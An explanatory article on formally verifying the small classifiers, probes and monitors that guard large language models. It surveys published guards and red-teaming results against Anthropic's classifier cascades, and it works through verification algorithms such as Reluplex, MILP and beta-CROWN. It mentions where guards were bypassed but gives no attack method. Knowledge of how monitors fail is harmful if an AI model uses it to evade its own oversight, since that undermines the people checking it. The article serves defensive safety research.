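# Formally verifying the small models that guard large ones

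## The guards, and the argument for verifying them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text. Companies that offer one to the public seldom rely on its training alone to prevent harmful answers. They add guards, which are learned components, usually much smaller than the model, that screen what users send, score what the model writes, or monitor what it does. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated condition on every input in a stated set. Nobody can do this for a network the size of a leading language model, but some guards are many thousands of times smaller, and a few researchers have begun to ask whether they can verify the guard instead. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues describe *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) as the first formal safety analysis of classifiers that guard language models.

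### The guards that one request meets

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question about chemistry. The text may first go to a prompt filter, a small classifier that looks for attempts to manipulate the model. The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes one that labels text "benign" or "malicious" and accepts 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. A broader safety classifier may then score how harmful the request is. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes one called Llama Guard 4, which reads the conversation and a list of forbidden categories. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it names the categories violated. The default list has 14 categories, from violent crimes to the abuse of code interpreters.

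If the question passes, the main model starts to process it. At each layer, and for each token, the network computes an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that led to probes in the public versions of its Gemini model. The simplest design is the linear probe. It multiplies each token's activation x by a fixed list of weights w, adds up the products, and averages the results over all n tokens:

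score = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) + b

Here b is a constant, and the probe raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold. The main model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Another safety classifier may score the answer as it appears. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents one that gives, after every token, a probability that the answer so far is unsafe. It signals harm when that probability reaches 0.975 at a single token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row, and the surrounding application decides whether to cut the answer off. Such a guard is also a monitor, meaning a model or probe that watches another model's outputs, reasoning or actions while that model runs and raises an alarm. The term refers to a role more than a design. A probe can serve as a monitor, and so can a second language model that follows what the main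 model does when it acts as an agent, running commands and editing files.

Reward models are used in training, so the chemistry question never reaches one. The main model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The same network can serve as both a guard and a reward model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a safety classifier for deployed systems and also describes using it as the feedback signal in training another model, which became safer without losing much of its helpfulness. A reward model's mistake can affect every answer the trained model later gives, while a guard's mistake at run time affects one exchange.

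### How large the guards are

A linear probe on one layer has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant, so a probe on activations of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters. Probes can also use several layers at once. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much computation this takes for a model with 46 such layers. The probe has 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 weights and takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

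Guards that take text as input are all much bigger. GLiGuard, which Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built to be compact, still has 300 million parameters. At the other end of the range, the larger version of Google's ShieldGemma has 27 billion.

| Guard | Input | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on 46 layers | activations | about 188,000 | Cunningham and colleagues |
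| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | prompts | 22 million or 86 million | Meta |
| GLiGuard | prompts and answers | 300 million | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard | prompts and answers | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Qwen Team |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | answers, with their prompts | 0.8 billion | Lenin and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 | prompts and answers, with images | 12 billion | Meta |
| ShieldGemma | prompts and answers | 9 or 27 billion | Lenin and colleagues |

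A guard model's published size can leave out some of its parameters. The "86M" in the first Prompt Guard's name excludes the word embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector. Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M* page lists another 192 million parameters for these, which brings the total to 278 million.

Guards have become both smaller and larger over time. The original *Llama Guard* (2023) had 7 billion parameters. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) compressed a version to 440 megabytes, small enough to run on a phone. Llama Guard 4 then grew to 12 billion parameters. But small guards are now closer in accuracy to large ones. Lenin and colleagues compared guards by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful answers caught. Averaged over six benchmarks, HaloGuard 2.0 scored 83.63, and the two larger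 Qwen3Guard models scored 83.57.

Many guards consist of a backbone, which turns the text into a vector, and a head, which turns the vector into a score. For verification, the size of the head is often more important than the size of the whole guard. The backbone of HaloGuard 2.0 produces a vector of 1,024 numbers, and its head maps that vector to two scores, "safe" and "unsafe". The head has 2 × 1,024 weights and two constants, or 2,050 of the guard's roughly 800 million parameters. GLiGuard's head also has one intermediate layer of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If its backbone produced vectors of 1,024 numbers, the head would have 2,048 such units and about 2.1 million parameters. Llama Guard 4 has no separate head of this kind, because it writes its verdict as text.

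### Constitutional Classifiers++

Developers often put a guard that needs little compute in front of one that needs more. Anthropic has published detailed figures for such a design, which it built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier screened prompts and another screened answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The system added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points.

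In the successor, a linear probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier scores the prompt and answer together. Anthropic fine-tuned this classifier from its small language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal.

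They also paid people to attack this system and three earlier ones. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
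| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design adds the least computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of roughly 1 percent on traffic to Claude Opus 4. However, the design does not have the lowest refusal rate. Anthropic announced an 87 percent drop in refusals, measured from the original 0.38. Measured from the 0.073 in the table, the drop is just under a third. The security figures suggest an improvement but rest on very few vulnerabilities. At the rate of the oldest system in the table, attackers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they found one.

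This design matters for verification because the probe, the smallest and simplest component in the system, gives the only verdict on about 94.5 percent of the traffic.

### Testing and proving

Everything known about these guards comes from tests, and a test result depends on what the testers thought to try. HaloGuard 2.0 missed 7.0 percent of the harmful answers in one benchmark and 30.1 percent in another. An early version had a respectable average F1 of 72.8, but when Lenin and colleagues built pairs in which the same prompt had one safe and one unsafe answer, it got only 13.9 percent of the pairs right. It had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the answer, which the ordinary benchmarks had not revealed. Anthropic's paid attackers also missed a weakness in the two-classifier system in the third row of the table. None of them found a single method that would draw out fully detailed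 answers to all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme later did.

Verification starts from a specification, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must satisfy. A network verifier is a program that tries to settle whether the condition holds across the whole set. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives the usual form of the question for a network N:

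Is there an x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold?

P describes the set of inputs, and Q describes the *unwanted* output. SAT (short for "satisfiable") means that some input x in that set produces the unwanted output. This x is a counterexample, so the property is false. UNSAT means that no such x exists, so the property is proved. The labels are easy to misread because UNSAT is the desired result.

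For example, suppose a toy guard takes two numbers, computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, and raises a flag when the score is above zero. The specification requires a flag for every point with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The score is lowest when x₁ is as small and x₂ as large as the set allows, which gives 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This is above zero, so no counterexample exists and the verdict is UNSAT. One calculation has proved the specification for infinitely many inputs. If the set is widened so that x₁ starts at 0, the lowest score becomes 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, the verdict is SAT, and the point (0, 1) is a counterexample. A tester who drew random points from this wider set would find that the guard flags about 97 in 100.

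Real networks need cleverer algorithms, which differ in whether they are sound and complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a method as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete because they use cautious estimates of what the network can output. When the estimates are too loose to settle whether a property holds, these methods return a third answer, which *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state and which is not evidence of a flaw in the guard.

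A verification method that is sound on paper can also be unsound when implemented in code. For this reason, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, includes a set of problems that all have a hidden counterexample. A verifier that answers UNSAT (no counterexample exists) on any of them probably has a bug.

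Three other techniques have confusingly similar names. Some guardrails, such as the programmable systems in the survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), check each answer against explicit rules as it arrives, whereas network verification covers a whole set of inputs in advance. Cryptographic proofs of inference show that a provider ran the stated model on the stated input, but not that the output was any good. In reinforcement learning, "verifiers" are programs that check a single answer, for instance by running code against tests, so that training can reward it.

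### The argument and its three premises

The case for verifying guards runs as follows.

1. Some guards are small enough for exact verification methods.
2. For these guards, someone can state a property that is worth proving.
3. A proof about the guard supports a claim about the whole system that the guard protects.

If all three premises hold for the same guard and the same property, mathematical guarantees can extend to systems whose main model is far too large to verify. Kezins and colleagues point out that attacking a guard rules out only the attacks that somebody tried, while a proof would rule out every failure in a defined set.

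The doubt about size is that a guard of 300 million parameters, though small beside a leading language model, is enormous for a verifier. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, all existing verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than modern foundation models. Kezins and colleagues add that the standard methods do not scale to the depth of the transformer, the architecture behind the text-reading guards in the table above, because estimation errors build up from layer to layer until the resulting limits are useless. Linear probes and heads avoid this problem, but they are only the last step of a long computation, and the rest of it stays unverified.

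A different worry about specifications is that nobody has a formal definition of harm. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) attributed much of the difficulty of building guardrails to establishing their requirements. People who work with these guards often disagree about individual cases. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors of an intermediate version of their guard, they attributed 19.4 percent to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1 percent to differences over policy. The Qwen Team gave its guard a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. Narrower properties, such as the requirement that a verdict stay the same after a small change of wording, are easier to write down, but their value is less obvious.

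This second premise is also in tension with the first. The smaller the verified part is, the less its inputs resemble anything a person can read. A proof about the head of HaloGuard 2.0 would concern a set of vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and somebody would still have to show that this set matches a recognisable class of answers.

A guard can be right while the system around it fails. During Anthropic's first public test, one participant seemed to have defeated the classifiers entirely. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error in the surrounding software. The classifier had flagged the harmful answer, but the system went on sending up to 128 more tokens to the user. No theorem about the classifier would have ruled out that error. Even when the software has no errors, a proof about one guard covers only that guard's part of the work. Llama Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512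 tokens at a time, so an application has to split a longer prompt and combine the verdicts, and a theorem about one segment does not by itself cover the whole prompt. A proof about a reward model is even further from covering the whole system, because a different network answers the user, and a proof about the scores used in training does not by itself constrain what that network learned from them.

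## How exact methods and bound propagation work

One calculation was enough for the toy guard in the previous section because its score was a linear function of its inputs. A linear function on a box takes its lowest value at a corner, and the signs of the weights determine which one. Most networks that verifiers handle alternate linear layers with ReLU units, which have a bend at zero. A unit is on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative. If every unit's state were known in advance, the whole network would be linear and the proof would be easy. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle units whose state is unknown.

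A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x)

The specification requires f(x) ≥ 0 for every x between −1 and 1. A person can see this is true, because the first unit always receives the larger number and ReLU never decreases. A verifier needs a mechanical procedure that either finds an x in this range with f(x) below zero or proves that none exists.

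The verifier first finds a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input of each unit. In the example, the first unit's input lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and the second unit's input lies between −1 and 1. A unit with l ≥ 0 is always on, and one with u ≤ 0 is always off. Researchers call both kinds stable. A unit is unstable if its limits lie on either side of zero, as they do for both units here.

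### Reluplex

Two unstable units have four combinations of on and off, and n units have 2ⁿ. The most obvious exact method solves a separate linear problem for each combination. For 300 units that would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ problems.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that puts off these choices for as long as possible. The algorithm is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a formula that mixes logic and arithmetic can be true. It builds on the simplex method, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex cannot express a ReLU, so Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation.

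On the example, with y₁ and y₂ for the outputs of the two units, a run might go like this:

1. Simplex ignores the ReLUs and finds x = 0, y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.1. The network's output is then −0.1, which is negative as required. But the first unit has input 0.5 and output 0, and the second has input 0 and output 0.1, so both pairs are wrong.
2. The algorithm repairs the first pair by setting y₁ to 0.5. This makes the network's output 0.4, so it raises y₂ to 0.6 to get back below zero.
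3. It repairs the second pair by raising x to 0.6. The first unit's input is now 1.1 and its output is still 0.5, so the first pair is wrong again.

The repairs could go on like this for some time, so Katz and colleagues had their program count the repairs to each pair and split a unit into its two cases when the count reached five. Suppose it splits the second unit. If that unit is on, x is at least 0, so the first unit's input is at least 0.5 and the first unit must be on too. The output is then (x + 0.5) − x = 0.5, which is not negative. If the second unit is off, the output equals y₁, which cannot be negative either. Both cases fail, so the program returns UNSAT without having to split the first unit.

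The step from "the second unit is on" to "the first must be on too" is an example of tightening limits during the search, which in practice removes the need for many splits. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 percent of the ReLUs often fixed the state of all the others. They also used conflict analysis. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but results from the fifth, the program can drop the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

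Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and the reported depth of nested splits never exceeded 69 for any property. The search could still be very long. One property, a ceiling on the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow, took 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days of computing to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. General-purpose solvers did worse. On eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex answered all eight, while the commercial solver Gurobi finished three in about a second and failed to finish the other five. According to its logs, Gurobi was quick whenever it could avoid splitting into cases.

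*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, the usual design for images. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes two other tools that use similar ideas. NeuralSAT records every combination of unit states that led to a contradiction, so it can skip whole branches later in the search. Marabou 2.0 adds up how far each ReLU pair is from agreement and tries to reduce the total.

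### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) asks for the lowest value of a linear function under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote a ReLU in this form with one extra variable, a, which must be 0 or 1. For a unit with input z, output y and limits l and u, the constraints are:

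- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

With a = 1, the last line becomes y ≤ z. Together with the second line, this forces y = z, and the first line then rules out negative z. With a = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be zero, and the second line rules out positive z. The variable a therefore switches the unit on or off. A stable unit doesn't need this variable, because its output is either always z or always 0.

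In the example, the solver minimises y₁ − y₂ under two such sets of constraints. The four switch settings divide the inputs as follows.

| First unit | Second unit | Possible x | Lowest f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| on | off | −0.5 to 0 | 0 |
| off | off | −1 to −0.5 | 0 |
| off | on | none | – |

The lowest value is 0, so the specification holds.

MILP solvers try to avoid checking every switch setting. They first let each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that can be solved quickly, but the constraints then no longer describe the ReLU exactly. For the second unit, the allowed pairs of input and output fill a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At x = −0.5 this triangle allows an output of 0.25, although the true output is 0. The lowest value in the linear program is therefore −0.25. This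 doesn't show whether the true minimum is also below zero, so the solver has to fix one of the switches and try again.

Tight values of l and u shrink the triangles and show that some units are stable. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a network that classifies handwritten digits, where the task was to prove that slight changes to an image would not change its classification. With all their techniques in place, the solver needed an average of 3.5 seconds and about two linear programs per image. When they computed l and u as if the input could be any image, rather than a slightly changed copy of one image, the averages rose to 58 seconds and 650 linear programs.

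### Interval bound propagation

In a deep network somebody has to work out l and u for units many layers from the input. Bound propagation does this by passing limits from layer to layer, and it can also produce a proof by itself if the limits on the final output are good enough. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, keeps one lower and one upper limit for every number in the network. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, the rules are:

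lower limit = W⁺ · l + W⁻ · u + b

upper limit = W⁺ · u + W⁻ · l + b

W⁺ is the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ is the same matrix with its positive entries set to zero. The lower limit thus combines positive weights with the lowest inputs and negative weights with the highest. A ReLU turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

In the example, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second's between 0 and 1. The lower limit on f is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, so the method cannot decide. No input brings f close to −1, because the first unit outputs 0 only if x is −0.5 or less, and the second outputs 1 only if x is 1. The method does not track that both units depend on the same x.

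The same loss occurs without any ReLU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin take two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and form their sum and their difference, each of which lies between −2 and 2. Adding the two gives 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4. The range has doubled in one step, and in a deep network such errors can multiply from layer to layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that interval limits are often loose for ordinary networks, but that a network trained with those limits as part of its objective can adapt until they are tight. Developers who train their own guard can use this method, but someone who has to verify a finished one cannot.

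### Zonotopes, CROWN and adjustable slopes

Better methods express the limits in terms of the input. One of them uses zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of points of the form

centre + ε₁ · g₁ + ε₂ · g₂ + …

where every ε can be any number from −1 to 1 and the g's are fixed vectors called generators. Two quantities that share an ε move together, so their common dependence on the input survives. Linear layers turn zonotopes into zonotopes exactly. For an unstable ReLU, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, the method adds one new generator to cover the error of replacing the bend with a straight band. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) works this out for a ReLU with an input between −1 and 1, which happens to be the second unit in the example. With x = ε₁, its output becomes 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂. The same construction for the first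 unit gives 0.5625 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.1875ε₃. Subtracting one from the other leaves 0.3125 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.1875ε₃, whose lowest value is −0.375. The limit is much better than −1, though still not good enough.

A zonotope puts two parallel lines around each ReLU. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced a method called CROWN, which can give the upper and lower lines different slopes. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, an unstable unit with input z satisfies:

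ReLU(z) ≤ u / (u − l) · (z − l)

ReLU(z) ≥ α · z, for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range from l to u. The lower line passes through the bend at zero and stays on or below the graph for any slope between 0 and 1.

CROWN works backwards from the output. To find a lower limit, it replaces each unit that has a positive weight with the unit's lower line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. It then substitutes the formula for the layer before and repeats the process until only the network's input remains. In the example, the first unit has weight +1 and the second has weight −1. The second unit's upper line is 0.5(x + 1), so:

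f(x) ≥ α(x + 0.5) − 0.5(x + 1) = (α − 0.5)x + 0.5α − 0.5

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its lowest value is at one end of the range. This gives a lower bound of −1 when α = 0, which is no better than the interval bound, and −0.5 when α = 1. When α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the lower bound is −0.25.

α-CROWN finds good slopes automatically. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes the idea, which is to treat the slopes as adjustable parameters and improve them by gradient ascent, much as in training a network. For slopes above 0.5 the limit in the example equals −0.5α, so lowering α raises the limit. Starting from α = 1 with a step size of 0.5, the slope moves to 0.75 and then to 0.5, and the limit rises from −0.5 to −0.375 and then to −0.25. Every slope along the way gives a valid limit. The verifier can stop at any time, and poor optimisation costs precision but never soundness.

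No choice of slope gets beyond −0.25 here, which is also the value that the linear program reached when its switches could take values between 0 and 1. The values match because, as Wang and colleagues proved, the best slopes give the same answer as the linear program with triangles, as long as the limits inside the network stay fixed. CROWN is faster because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which suit a GPU, while linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel.

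### Branch and bound with β-CROWN

When the best limit is still below zero, branch and bound splits the problem into cases, computes limits for each case, discards the cases that these limits prove, and splits the others again. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that this scheme includes earlier exact methods as special cases.

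In the example, splitting the second unit means splitting at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, both units are on and f is exactly 0.5. For x < 0, the second unit outputs 0, so f equals ReLU(x + 0.5), which is at least 0. The lower bounds for the two cases are 0.5 and 0. Neither is negative, so the proof is complete after one split.

Splitting the first unit, at x = −0.5, also works, but only if the verifier then updates the second unit's range. In the case x ≥ −0.5, the second unit's old upper line, 0.5(x + 1), gives f(x) ≥ 0.5x, which can still be as low as −0.25. Raising the lower end of that unit's range from −1 to −0.5 changes the upper line to ⅔(x + 0.5). This gives f(x) ≥ ⅓(x + 0.5), which is never negative in this case. Practical verifiers therefore devote computation to updating limits inside the network and choosing which unit to split. A common rule estimates how much splitting each unit would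 raise the final limit, and splits the unit with the highest estimate.

The example avoids one difficulty because it splits directly on the input. In a deeper network, "unit 57 is on" is a condition on some complicated combination of inputs, so it does not restrict the inputs to a smaller box. Ordinary CROWN cannot use such a condition. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds it to the formula with a multiplier β, which can be any nonnegative number. For a unit with input z, the formula gains the term −βz in the case z ≥ 0 and +βz in the case z < 0. The added term is never positive within its own case, so a lower limit on the new expression there is also a valid lower limit on the old one.

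Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on x, which lies between −1 and 1, in the case where x ≥ 0. If it ignores the condition x ≥ 0, the bound is −1. Including the condition changes the expression to x − βx = (1 − β)x, whose minimum over the whole range from −1 to 1 is −|1 − β|. At β = 1 this is 0, the correct bound. The verifier does not have to change the box, and it can find β by gradient ascent together with the slopes.

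The multipliers can also show that a case is impossible. In the worked example, the first unit cannot be off while the second is on, since x would have to be both below −0.5 and at least 0. In this case f would equal −x. Adding the two conditions to f with the same multiplier β gives −x + β(x + 0.5) − βx = −x + 0.5β, which is never below 0.5β − 1. This lower limit grows without bound as β grows, which can only happen if the case contains no inputs. CROWN without multipliers misses such contradictions, which is why, as Wang and colleagues note, branch and bound is complete with β-CROWN but not with plain CROWN.

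A GPU can bound many cases at once. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, β-CROWN evaluates thousands of subproblems in parallel as batches of matrix multiplications, and the underlying software library can process up to hundreds of thousands in one pass. Wang and colleagues tested their method, β-CROWN, on 100 properties of a small image classifier and compared it with an older method that solves a linear program for every case. The older method examined about 1,000 cases per property in an average of 2,368 seconds, while β-CROWN examined about 208,000 in 118 seconds. That is about 4,000 times as many cases per second, although the two sets of figures come from different publications and some runs hit a one-hour limit. The older method made more progress per case, but it left 36 percent of the properties unsettled, compared with only 3 percent for β-CROWN. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, has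 won several of the yearly verification contests.

### NP-completeness and unstable neurons

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one set of linear conditions and produces an output that meets another is NP-complete. Every known algorithm for this problem takes exponential time in the worst case, and faster hardware does not change that growth. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for all other NP-complete problems.

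The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues translated such a formula into a network with one input per letter, where 1 means true and 0 means false:

- "not A" becomes 1 − a.
- "A or B or C" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise.
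- The network's output is the sum of all the clause values, and the specification asks whether it can equal the number of clauses.

An input that produces this output is a solution of the formula, and the verdict UNSAT means the formula has no solution. A verifier that was always fast and correct would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The translation needs one more part, because the inputs of a network can be fractions such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit of ReLUs that was supposed to accept only numbers close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this circuit in fact accepts every number between 0 and 1, and replaced it with

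ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired a gap in the other half of the proof, so the theorem stands. In addition, they showed that the problem remains just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. A guard's head with one layer of ReLUs, like GLiGuard's, is therefore not easy to verify merely because it is shallow.

Their repaired argument also shows that the difficulty lies in guessing which units are on and which are off. Once those guesses are made, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. With k unstable units there are at most 2ᵏ guesses. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem becomes tractable when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, and stable units do not count towards that limit. A head with 2,000 ReLUs, of which 20 are unstable, needs at most about a million linear programs.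 If all 2,000 are unstable, it could need up to 2²⁰⁰⁰, which is infeasible. A linear probe has no ReLUs, so a single calculation settles linear specifications such as the one for the toy guard.

Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to verification time. The same network can be easy or hard depending on the set of inputs, since a wider set pushes more units across zero. Katz and colleagues proved for one ACAS Xu network that its advice at a particular input does not change when each input number shifts by up to a given amount. The times for five amounts were:

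| Largest change allowed | Seconds to prove |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

Allowing changes ten times as large made the proof take about 2,400 times as long, with no change to the network.

### Attention and layer normalisation

The transformers behind most text-reading guards contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. An attention layer computes three vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies queries with keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verifier for such networks and identified two main obstacles. Attention multiplies and divides quantities that both vary with the input, whereas a linear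 layer multiplies a varying quantity by a fixed weight. Each token's result also depends on all the other tokens, so CROWN's backward substitution requires a lot of computation. To reduce it, the verifier passes limits forwards through the attention layers and uses the backward method elsewhere.

For a product xy, with x between lₓ and uₓ and y between l_y and u_y, their lower limit is a plane:

xy ≥ l_y · x + lₓ · y − lₓ · l_y

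Subtracting this plane from the product gives an error of (x − lₓ)(y − l_y), which is at most the width of one range times the width of the other. If earlier layers have made both ranges twice as wide as they need to be, the worst error is four times as large, whereas doubling both limits for a ReLU only doubles the error. This faster growth is one reason why estimates deteriorate so quickly in deep transformers. Transformers also compute many products. With 512 tokens, and queries and keys of 64 numbers each, a single attention head multiplies nearly 17 million pairs of numbers to get its scores.

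A second lower plane is exact where the first is loosest. For x and y both between −1 and 1, the two planes are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. Each falls to −3 at one corner of the square, although xy is never below −1. Taking the higher plane at each point would give a tighter bound, but that bound is not linear. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) points out that carrying both planes through every later operation makes the number of planes grow exponentially.

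Their solution reuses the methods for ReLUs. The larger of two numbers p and q equals q + ReLU(p − q), so a verifier can place a line with an adjustable slope under this ReLU, as α-CROWN does. In the example with the square, a slope of 0.5 gives the average of the two planes, which is −1 everywhere and matches the true minimum. Plain intervals would also give −1 for this product, but they would lose the dependence on x and y that later layers need. Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten small text classifiers that label sentences as positive or negative. It gave tighter results than the best earlier method on most of the 1,400 tasks, but took more time. They still describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

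Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If there are two scores, each between −1 and 1, the true weight on the first token lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately would give a range from 0.07 to 3.69, even though a weight can never exceed 1, because this doesn't account for the same exponential appearing in both. Shi and colleagues bound a division x/y by first bounding 1/y and then the product of x and 1/y, which again introduces the errors that come from bounding a product.

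Layer normalisation, which transformers apply around each attention layer, raises the same difficulty. It subtracts a vector's average from each of its numbers, then divides the results by the vector's standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on every number in the vector, so it varies with the input. If the verifier can only establish that it lies between 0.1 and 1, its reciprocal could be anywhere from 1 to 10, which widens the limits on every number in the vector.

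Splitting into cases helps less with products and exponentials than with ReLUs. One split makes a ReLU exactly linear on each side, but a product or an exponential stays curved on every smaller range, so further splits shrink the error without removing it. Where to split is also not obvious, since these functions have no sharp corner like the ReLU's at zero. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended branch and bound to such functions using a precomputed table of good splitting points, and the method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

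### How hard transformers are in theory

The theoretical results for transformers are worse than NP-completeness, though they concern a different question. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether a given transformer classifier accepts any text at all. It proves that this is undecidable for an idealised class of transformers with unlimited text length, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. With a maximum text length, the problem is NP-complete if the maximum counts in full towards the size of the problem, as if written in tally marks. If only the number of digits in it counts, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, a class of problems that can require exponential time even to check a proposed solution. For transformers that compute with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, the problem is decidable at any text length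 but still at least as hard as anything in NEXPTIME.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind of attention that looks at a single position at a time. It proves that checking whether such a transformer accepts any text, or whether two accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for these tasks takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. This is because a small transformer can count so high that the length of the shortest text it accepts may be doubly exponential in the transformer's size.

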